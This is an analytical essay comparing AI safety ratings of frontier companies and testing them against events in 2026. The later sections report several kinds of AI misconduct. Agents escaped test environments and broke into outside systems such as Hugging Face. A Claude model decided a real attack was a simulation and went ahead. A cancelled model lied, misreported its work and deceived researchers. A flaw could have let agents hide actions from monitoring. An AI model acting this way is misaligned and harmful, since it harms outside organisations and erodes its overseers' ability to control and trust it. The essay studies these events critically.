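IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that the researchers scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were all in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

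The averages are not directly comparable. Scores rose in 2024 largely because companies could publish new information in their reports to the index, and each company did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers changed many of the indicators and added several companies that did not write reports, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

These changes in who was scored explain only part of the fall in 2025. Six companies that were also in the 2024 edition lost 93 points between them, about 70% of it from Mistral (37) and Meta (29). Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six points or fewer, which the new indicators alone might explain. The clearest evidence of a real decline is information that a company has stopped publishing. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but not in 2025.

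Nine of the 2025 indicators concern computing power, including how companies allocate it. Full answers might help outsiders estimate what share goes to safety, but computing power and training data were among the subjects companies revealed least about.

### Why raters reward disclosure

A company can disclose a lot or a little about a product regardless of how safe it is. IBM came first for transparency in 2025 with a score of 95, which mostly reflects how thoroughly it documents its work. But Wang and colleagues had given it 0% for both red-teaming and securing model weights a year earlier, and it had not published a safety framework by March 2025. IBM may have improved since, and it may face fewer extreme risks than companies with more powerful models.

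Some secrecy also makes people safer, because a detailed description of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company had met each of their indicators on the subject. Other companies could presumably disclose as much without revealing enough to help a thief.

Rewarding disclosure is useful in practice because outsiders need information from companies to check what they do. Scores based only on companies' own publications are also fair in one respect, since every company can raise its score by publishing more. Scores can also change behaviour, as the new information in the 2024 transparency reports shows. But companies can also raise their scores by putting more effort into paperwork. Those that wrote their own reports for the transparency index scored considerably higher than those that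 did not.

Raters and companies can also mean different things by openness. Mistral complained to Axios that the Future of Life Institute's index penalises companies that let anyone download their models' weights. Mistral argued that independent scrutiny of such models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. Outsiders can run tests with downloadable weights that a closed model does not allow, but they still can't see what data went into the model or what the company found in its own tests. Among companies with downloadable models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 in the 2025 transparency index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

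### Weaker promises to pause

The most important promises in safety frameworks have been promises to stop. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy as saying that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if progress outran the company's ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. This requirement applied regardless of what other companies were doing.

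The version that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 drops this duty. The company now promises to put safeguards in place, publish its safety evaluations and report regularly on how it is handling risks. Anthropic says it would not stop alone because, if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

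Anthropic's executives gave the same reason in public. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

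The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But none of the three offered to stop first, and all wanted companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together under terms that everyone could verify.

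OpenAI has been changing its Preparedness Framework just as its models reach the limits in it, which makes it hard for outsiders to say whether the company kept its promises. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI had paused some training and said it was applying tougher safeguards than before, and the new rules may turn out to be stricter.

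The argument against one company stopping alone is serious and follows from the race model, but its weight depends on the length of the pause and the size of the lead. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. On those figures, a leading company that stopped indefinitely would lose its lead, but one that stopped for a few weeks might not.

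Anthropic's conduct later in the year fits this distinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he argued that the field must slow down. Anthropic had by then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

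Critics object that a promise to pause was supposed to bind the company precisely when competition made pausing difficult. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited Anthropic for announcing the change instead of quietly breaking its rule. But he thought it had broken promises that others had relied on, and that this would make trust harder between companies and between companies and governments. He also asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

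This objection also bears on the joint pause that the companies say they would accept, because each would join only if it believed that its rivals would stop too. Strict verification could replace some of that trust, but each company would still have to expect the others to honour the agreement even when doing so put them at a disadvantage. When a company withdraws earlier promises under competitive pressure, its rivals have less reason to expect that.

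### The advantage of promising little

Suppose one company makes ten safety promises and keeps seven, while another makes two and keeps both. A score for keeping promises gives the first company 70% and the second 100%, although the first has done more. The first company can also reach 100% by withdrawing the three promises it was going to break, without changing its conduct.

The White House scores largely avoid this problem because all 16 companies signed the same eight commitments, and none could shorten the list. But companies that never signed, including xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, have no score, so they could not score badly. The list also fitted some companies poorly. Several that largely did not develop models scored zero for protecting model weights.

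A better method would keep every promise on record and sort it as kept, broken or withdrawn. The first company in the example would then have seven kept promises and three withdrawn ones, and readers could see what it had abandoned. Raters would also need to allow for good reasons to withdraw a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for Anthropic's new policy, thought the company's strategy of specific commitments had been a mistake from the start. A company that fears any change will count against it may keep a bad rule or avoid making useful ones.

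Anthropic now publishes some of the records that such a method would need. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the wording of goals it has completed or substantially changed. One goal, set in February 2026, was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. By 1 January 2027, the method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme combined. Anthropic said it was moderately confident of succeeding, and reported that it had met the goal on 6 October 2026.

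This promise is clear and has a deadline, so a rater can score it easily. But Anthropic set the goal and judged the result, and missing it would not have required the company to stop training or releasing anything. If raters count it equally with the old promise to pause, a company can improve its record by replacing a demanding promise with an easier one.

Thresholds can change as well. The contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to two thresholds since the previous report, one for the automation of AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. An update may correct a badly written threshold or make it easier to avoid crossing. A rater who reads only the current text would not know that a threshold had changed.

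### When the law requires a framework

Governments have begun to turn some voluntary promises into legal duties. The European Union's AI Act sets binding obligations for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Companies can voluntarily sign the accompanying Code of Practice as a way to show that they are meeting those obligations.

In the United States, the main laws are state laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, wrote the idea of a safety framework into law. Anthropic counts this among the successes of its earlier policy. The Future of Life Institute also listed Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws in force or due to take effect, and showed its reviewers which provisions related to each part of its index. It provided this information only as context and did not give developers less credit for doing what a law required.

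Once the law requires a framework, publishing one is weak evidence of a company's priorities. The White House scores already included some uninformative indicators. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models could do, which is also good advertising, so that point did not distinguish between them. A point for having a framework will become equally uninformative among companies covered by the same laws. For companies in different places, it may mainly reflect which laws apply to them.

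California's fines for breaking a framework also give companies a new reason to promise less. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy. According to Calvin, it has no binding provisions on the models Anthropic uses internally. If he is right, a rater who scores only the main policy may give Anthropic credit for promises that regulators would not enforce. Raters would need to check which document has legal force and score that one separately.

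Laws that set the same minimum for everyone could reduce the advantage of promising little, but only partly if each company chooses its own thresholds. Amodei has proposed going further by having companies assess the risks of new models before training them or using them internally, and by giving regulators the power to block training or release. Raters could then check regulators' decisions as well as companies' documents.

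The duties may change. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law, and Calvin argued that the bill would make it very hard for the federal government to block a company's AI system. thezvi thought the draft was stronger in some ways than an earlier proposal and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

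## Where the surveys agree and differ

Three of the surveys score companies on safety and can be compared directly, because five companies appear in all three. The table ranks those five against one another, using the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues, and AI Lab Watch as it stood in July 2025.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 study | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
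|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (2.66) | 1 (34%) | 1 (27%) |
| OpenAI | 2 (2.28) | 2 (33%) | 3 (17%) |
| Google DeepMind | 3 (2.01) | 4 (20%) | 2 (21%) |
| Meta | 4 (1.32) | 3 (21%) | 4 (5%) |
| xAI | 5 (0.65) | 5 (16%) | 5 (3%) |

Anthropic is first and xAI last in every column. The surveys disagree about the companies in between, ranking Google DeepMind anywhere from second to fourth. It does worst with SaferAI, which scores only safety frameworks. Many of the commitments in Google DeepMind's framework are optional, and Meta's are more detailed on monitoring models after release.

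Spearman's rank correlation expresses this agreement as a number, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. To calculate it, square each company's difference in rank and add the squares. Between the index and SaferAI, only Google DeepMind and Meta differ, by one place each, so the sum is 2. For five companies, the formula gives:

1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9

The index and AI Lab Watch also have a correlation of 0.9, and SaferAI and AI Lab Watch have a correlation of 0.7. There are 120 ways to order five companies, and only five of them have a correlation of 0.9 or more with a given order, so a correlation that high would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

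The high correlations depend partly on which editions are compared. In July 2025 all three surveys had current scores, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) still ranked xAI (1.23) above Meta (1.06). That edition has a correlation of 0.7 with SaferAI and 0.8 with AI Lab Watch. SaferAI's ranking may also have changed since its study, because it updated its ratings in July 2026.

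Ranks also don't show how far apart the companies are. The surveys all place Anthropic ahead of Meta, but Meta's score is 62% of Anthropic's in SaferAI's study, 50% in the index and 19% on AI Lab Watch.

### How independent are the scores?

Agreement between the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch surveys is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their scores separately. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and the evidence behind them, from SaferAI, and most of its list of safety research from AI Lab Watch.

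The Future of Life Institute seems to have borrowed more from SaferAI in 2025. Its *Risk Governance* (2025), an indicator sheet for that summer's index, lists criteria and weights that follow SaferAI's scheme and gives each company a percentage, such as 48% for Anthropic and 15% for Meta. Its *Risk Identification* (2025) has the same format. The index's panel then gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C for their frameworks, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI a D+. SaferAI's totals that month split the companies into the same two groups, at 33% to 35% and 18% to 22%.

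The reviewers could have reached the same view by reading the frameworks, but if they relied on sheets that already contained scores, their grades were not an independent assessment. In 2026 the institute said it left all scoring to its reviewers, who graded Google DeepMind's framework (C) above Meta's (C−), the reverse of SaferAI's order. That suggests some independence, although both companies had updated their frameworks in the meantime.

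The borrowed material affects two domains of the 2026 index, safety frameworks and existential safety, and these five companies stay in the same order without them. The closest pair is OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's six domain scores add up to 6 × 2.28 = 13.68. Its C+ for safety frameworks means a score between 2.3 and 2.7, and its D+ for existential safety means one between 1.3 and 1.7, so its other four scores add up to at least 13.68 − 2.7 − 1.7 = 9.28. Subtracting the lowest possible scores for Google DeepMind's grades in the same two domains leaves at most 12.06 − 2.0 − 1.0 = 9.06.

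All three surveys still depend heavily on the same public documents, so one misleading report can affect every score. Tests of the models provide more independent evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* ranked models by their behaviour on six tests, including tests of how easily people could pressure them into giving false answers and how useful they were for answering hazardous questions about viruses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came first, which supports Anthropic's position at the top. However, the index also counts some of the Center for AI Safety's tests, so this evidence isn't entirely separate.

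All three surveys also focus on catastrophes, such as biological attacks or AI systems escaping human control. Someone more worried about chatbots' effects on mental health or education could choose different criteria and get a different ranking. One of the index's own reviewers criticised companies for an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities", and another called the current harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute agrees that the domain probably understates harm, because it leaves out effects that are hard to measure, including the concentration of power and environmental damage.

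### Who is rated and who is missing

The 2020 survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues covered 72 projects, most of them small or medium-sized. The 2026 index covers nine large companies, four of which (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) did not exist in 2020.

New companies explain only part of the difference. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no AGI project at Alibaba, but they listed projects at Baidu, Tencent and Microsoft. The index rates Alibaba Cloud and none of the other three. The 2020 survey looked for groups working towards AGI, whereas the index selects companies mainly by how capable their released models are. A company can therefore appear in one and not the other even if its work hasn't changed.

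SaferAI's study and the index together cover 16 companies, but only five appear in both. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA appear only in SaferAI's study, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai appear only in the index.

These gaps follow from the selection rules. SaferAI rates companies that have published a framework, and its 12 companies are the same 12 on METR's list. A company can avoid a low score from SaferAI by publishing nothing. Stelling and colleagues name 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute among the developers that promised a framework and did not produce one. None of the three scorecards rates any of these four. The index can give an F to a company with no framework, but a new laboratory that has not released a model will not appear on the leaderboard, however much computing power it has.

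Amazon and Microsoft are the most surprising omissions from the Future of Life Institute's index. According to *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, both were among the seven companies that the British government asked for safety policies before its 2023 summit. SaferAI gave each 18%, the median score in its study. Those scores cover the companies' promises but leave out much of what the index would examine, such as test results, treatment of whistleblowers and lobbying. AI Lab Watch gave Microsoft 3%, mostly for its safety research, and did not rate Amazon. The institute says it plans to add companies and regions to the index.

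### What experts thought companies should do

The criteria in the three scorecards came from different sources. Stein-Perlman relied on his own judgement, SaferAI adapted practices from older industries, and the Future of Life Institute drew on existing research and codes of practice. A survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, can be used to check these criteria.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed 51 experts from AGI companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere, out of 92 contacted in April and May 2023. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what AGI developers should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

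Most respondents agreed with every statement except one, that developers should notify other developers about certain matters. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed, and the average rating was 1.39. The statement about avoiding jumps in capability drew the most disagreement, at 16.2%. The experts seem to have been more willing to add safety measures than to limit the pace of capability gains.

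This broad agreement is weaker evidence of consensus than it appears. The researchers chose the experts partly because they were available and willing to take part, and people who doubted the whole subject may have been less likely to answer. The statements were also abstract, which the researchers think raised agreement. People can more easily support outside audits in general than agree on who should do them and what happens if a model fails. Respondents took a median of 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement.

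Staff of AGI companies agreed more strongly (1.54) than academics (1.16) or people in civil society (1.36). If the respondents were typical, staff opposition to these practices is therefore unlikely to explain the companies' low scores on the scorecards. They may not have been typical, since the researchers looked for people with expertise in AGI safety and governance.

The table compares some of the best-supported practices with the scorecards. "None disagreed" means that respondents either agreed, were neutral or answered "I don't know".

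| Practice | Experts' response | Where the scorecards measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 98% agreed, none disagreed | All three |
| Audits of models by outsiders | 98% agreed | The index, and partly SaferAI |
| Restrictions on how models are used | 98% agreed, none disagreed | SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, as protection against misuse |
| Monitoring systems and their uses | 98% agreed | SaferAI, and the index for in-house use |
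| Publishing an alignment strategy | None disagreed | The index, and partly AI Lab Watch |
| Checking customers' identities | None disagreed | No indicator in the index or category on AI Lab Watch |
| Internal review before publication | 98% agreed | No indicator in the index or category on AI Lab Watch |
| "Safety vs. capabilities" | None disagreed | None measures the balance |

The scorecards cover most of the list, partly by design. Stelling and colleagues say many of their criteria include practices that the experts supported.

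One of the two omissions that matter for comparing safety and capability work is internal review before publication. A company that withholds a safety paper because its review found the paper would help attackers has followed the experts' advice, but it loses credit on any scorecard that counts papers.

No respondent disagreed with the statement on the balance between safety and capability work, but none of the scorecards measures that balance, probably because companies keep the necessary figures private.

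The choice of criteria also affects companies' absolute scores. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge scored companies' policies against 42 practices that the British government had listed in 2023. No company met more than 82% of them. On SaferAI's criteria, the best company scored 34%. The two studies assessed different documents, but a gap this large is probably due more to SaferAI's stricter criteria than to any decline in companies' policies.

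### Companies that publish more

Two companies can behave the same way and get different scores because one publishes more. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation.

The institute's questionnaire is one remedy for limited disclosure by companies. The institute also leaves out indicators on which companies disclose too little to compare. For example, it does not assess spending on protecting model weights from theft. This prevents an unfair comparison, but a company's score then does not reflect whether it has neglected that protection.

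SaferAI tried to remove the effect of publication volume by scoring only frameworks. Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in October 2024, Semafor reported, but was behind Meta by July 2025. Meta had also published a framework between those dates, so the change in order doesn't show how much of Google DeepMind's earlier lead came from the volume of its publications.

Counting only frameworks shifts the bias from favoring companies that publish many papers to favoring companies that write detailed policies.

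### Companies under Chinese rules

Another reason Chinese companies score badly on public documents is that Chinese law makes them deal with regulators on many safety matters, which they can do without publishing a safety framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the rules require companies to file algorithms, assess security before release and keep records of where training data came from. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Some technical standards are officially voluntary but nearly compulsory, because regulators use them to judge whether a company has obeyed the law.

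The institute lets its reviewers decide how much credit to give for complying with these rules. SaferAI's study leaves out Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published frameworks. Leaving them out avoids penalising them for disclosing information in other ways, but it means the study provides no information about them.

The institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses the risks of the most advanced AI or sets out how to assess them. Reviewers therefore had little reason to assume that the three Chinese companies had privately tested their models for dangerous capabilities, and gave all three an F for risk assessment.

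Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did much better on current harms, where tests of models' behaviour count for more. Both received a C−, while Meta received a D− and xAI and Mistral received Fs. A bias towards companies that publish more could explain this pattern, as could rules that make companies careful about everyday harms but don't require them to prepare for extreme ones. Both may be partly right, but neither explains why DeepSeek, which is under the same national laws, received only a D−.

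Location by itself is also a poor predictor of disclosure. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), American companies scored higher on average than others, but the two lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney, are also American.

### Do companies respond to ratings?

Raters hope public scores will encourage companies to improve. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

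The clearest evidence concerns what companies publish. They disclosed new information in the reports they wrote for the 2024 transparency index. G42 came third in SaferAI's study with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write. This suggests that a rater's advice can improve a document, at least by the rater's own criteria, but it is little evidence about the effect of a bad score.

The spread of safety frameworks is weaker evidence that ratings change what companies do. In October 2024 SaferAI gave xAI 0 out of 5 and labelled Meta and Mistral "very weak", according to TIME's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. Meta and xAI then published frameworks, but all three companies had promised to do so in Seoul five months before the ratings, and that promise could explain why Meta and xAI acted. Mistral did not publish a framework, so a promise and a bad rating together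 were not always enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the company's 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar standards within a few months. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but the dates partly support its account, since SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index did not exist until late 2024 and so cannot have prompted those first frameworks.

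Scores have not improved steadily with repeated grading. Seven companies appear in each of the last three editions of the index, and their average score rose from 1.40 in July 2025 to 1.64 in December, then fell to 1.47 in July 2026. Anthropic's score barely moved, at 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66. DeepSeek's rose from 0.37 to 1.02, then fell to 0.47. The grading may also have become stricter, so these scores don't rule out that it led companies to improve.

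Companies can also respond to a rater without changing much. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute welcomed Z.ai's indication that it was developing a plan for existential risks. In the next edition of its ratings, the institute still gave Z.ai an F for existential safety and called its reliance on government guidance "complete passivity". xAI stopped answering the institute's survey in 2026. Its reasons are unknown, but a company that expects a bad grade has little to gain from taking part.

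## Whether ratings match conduct: the events of 2026

The Future of Life Institute stopped gathering evidence for its July 2026 index on 3 June. Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic, the index's two highest-ranked companies, disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks, such as writing and running software, with little supervision. These intrusions are a rough test of the ratings, since a good safety grade should help predict which companies can control their own systems.

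### What the companies disclosed

The best-known incident took place in July, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models, running with reduced safeguards, escaped their isolated test environment, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

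Later figures suggest a much wider problem. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that his complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in the July attack and that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June. No court has ruled on these allegations.

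OpenAI has separately told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The two totals measure different things, because one loss of control can affect several organisations or none and need not involve a successful attack.

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had reached real computer systems. The company explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that an outside firm had misconfigured the test environment. As in OpenAI's case, the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that one of these models, Claude Mythos 5, had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately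 given the model internet access, so that case involved no failure to isolate it.

Both companies accept that their models' behaviour was part of the problem. A weak barrier explains how an agent could leave a test, but not why it then attacked someone. In one of Anthropic's cases, Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that an action would be a real attack if the environment were real, but then concluded that it was a simulation. OpenAI called its own breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

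### What had already happened by 3 June

Some of the problems began before the index's cut-off but became public only later.

| When it happened | What happened | When the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 to April 2026 | Anthropic ran contractors' chats without its filters against biological weapons | 14 August 2026 |
| April 2026 | A Claude model entered a real computer system during a test, the first of the three incidents | 30 July 2026 |
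| May 2026 | OpenAI's agents began to show the behaviour that led to the July breach | 26 August 2026 |

The missing filters show how little outsiders may know about a safeguard that a company has announced, though the lapse did not involve hacking. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew on Anthropic's August risk report, which showed that the filters had not covered a large group of users for 11 months. The index had listed Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which are filters of this kind, among the industry's constructive efforts on existential safety. The filters existed, but the reviewers had no way of knowing about the gap.

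Anthropic did not know about the April incident either. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter that the incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own breach. The Future of Life Institute treats its reliance on companies' honesty as a limitation, but even an honest answer would have been wrong if the institute had asked Anthropic in May whether its models had ever entered outside systems.

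CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the agent behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach emerged more than two months beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed some signs that its models were breaking out of test environments and failed to act on others.

The index had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, largely because it ran a broad set of tests and used a variety of outside testers. It had also praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and misalignment. Anthropic later wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", and it has since added tests for the behaviour. The grades may still have fairly described how much testing the companies did.

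The reviewers came closer to anticipating the July breach in their written advice than in their letter grades. They had told OpenAI to assess the risks of using new models internally before giving them to most of its staff. This was relevant because only OpenAI used the model mainly responsible for the breach. However, the breach happened during testing, which was not the stage they had advised on.

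### Why the incidents came from highly rated companies

One possible explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic have more opportunities for accidents because they build some of the most capable agents and test them heavily. Testing for hacking ability is particularly risky because the tester often removes a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. The index gives companies credit for such tests, so a company that never runs them will get a poor grade for risk assessment even though it avoids the risk of a model escaping during one.

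If exposure is the main cause, companies with lower grades should have more incidents as they run more agents and those agents improve. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson made a related argument, saying that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a challenge "that's been identified by every major AI lab".

The amount of agent use could explain the high number of incidents without showing that the grades are valid. Suppose a company with a good grade has 80 incidents in 10 million hours of use, while a company with a failing grade has 20 in one million. The first company has four times as many incidents but a lower rate (8 per million hours, compared with 20), so the grades would have ranked the two correctly. If the second company had only 8 incidents, the rates would be equal. The amount of use would then explain the whole difference in incident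 counts, and the grades would have been useless for predicting this kind of accident.

The top-rated companies may also look harder for incidents and admit more of them. If so, the number of known incidents should jump whenever a company searches its records, and a thorough search at a low-rated company should turn up many that it never reported. The first prediction fits Anthropic, which found its incidents soon after it started looking, and OpenAI, whose totals grew during a broad review of its models' activity.

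Under this explanation, the companies deserve less credit than they might seem to. Anthropic looked for cases only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the UK AI Security Institute discovered the fourth case involving Claude. Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, so OpenAI may not have volunteered the figure of more than 80. The companies were more open than a company that hides its records, but they disclosed much of this information after the damage had occurred.

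A more worrying possibility is that the ratings reveal little about operational safety, meaning how well a company controls its systems from day to day. None of the index's 37 indicators is devoted to whether test environments can contain the agents in them. The closest indicator covers internal monitoring, and OpenAI earned credit there for its existing system. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. That weakness may not have affected the system the index credited, but finding it required access the index's reviewers did not have.

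If the ratings are uninformative, the rate of incidents should be unrelated to the grades, even after adjusting for how many agents each company runs and how hard it looks for incidents. The known incidents can't test that prediction because there are no comparable figures for lower-graded companies. They do show that a high grade did not ensure basic control over agents in tests, but not that the companies with Fs are safer. Running more agents probably explains much of why OpenAI and Anthropic had these accidents first, and the companies' searches explain when the public heard about so many of them, but neither explains why the grades did not indicate the risk.

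### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful figure would be the number of incidents per hour of agent use, which would require every company to report under the same rules. Voluntary reports are a poor basis for this figure because a company can lower its reported rate by not looking for incidents. The rules would have to define an incident and include failed attempts to leave a test environment, because whether an attempt succeeds may depend on luck. Companies would also have to report hours separately by model capability and by whether the agent ran with safeguards, since an hour of a weak model answering emails is hardly comparable to an hour of a strong one trying to hack.

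Even if reporting were compulsory, some companies would search harder for incidents than others. Outside auditors could correct for this by searching a random sample of each company's agent records by the same method. If they examined 100,000 records at each of two companies and found 5 undisclosed incidents at one and 50 at the other, differences in what the companies publicize could not explain the gap.

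The time between an incident and its discovery would also be informative, because it depends less on how many agents a company runs than on whether anyone is watching them. Anthropic took about three months to find its first incident. OpenAI's delay is harder to measure because it noticed some of the early signs but did not act on them.

### Pauses and a cancelled release

Companies' reactions to the incidents are also evidence of how they weigh safety against capability. A company that stops a training run or scraps a product gives up time and money, which it does not do by saying that safety comes first. Such choices can therefore be better evidence than documents, as long as the company would otherwise have preferred to carry on.

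| Choice | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer; other research and products continued |
| OpenAI's September pause | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, for 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October, without internet access |
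| GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments, for several weeks | Anthropic resumed testing under new rules |

Both OpenAI pauses affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The August pause was narrower than some headlines implied. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* states that it was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". OpenAI's loss therefore depends on how much computing power stood idle. If the paused training normally used a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, stopping it for 14 days would have idled the equivalent of 2.8 days of the company's total. The loss would be smaller if OpenAI gave the spare capacity to other capability research.

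The September pause followed a smaller incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the problem. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training.

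OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relayed a harsher Wall Street Journal account, in which the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, so in cancelling it the company gave up a product that customers would probably have wanted.

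A sceptic would reply that businesses don't want an agent that ignores its instructions and misreports its work. As with training on human feedback, the safe decision may also have been the commercial one. OpenAI was also selling a replacement less than two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut and that OpenAI claimed to beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work.

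The pauses raise similar doubts. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the July breach but paused only after public embarrassment. Its two pauses lasted a total of 25 days, and the first covered only some of its training. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. METR and Redwood said they had not verified its fixes for the weaknesses they had found.

In OpenAI's favour, it gave up training time and a release while competing closely with Anthropic, whereas the race model predicts that rivals will cut precautions when their lead is small. The second pause is better evidence than the first because it followed a less serious incident but also stopped internal use of the models. This suggests that OpenAI had become quicker to stop. The flaws OpenAI found also show that the time was not wasted.

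These decisions show that safety concerns could delay OpenAI's work by weeks after something had gone wrong. They give little evidence that it would accept a delay of many months or stop work before an accident. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems it is "unable to sufficiently safeguard", but it decides for itself which systems those are.

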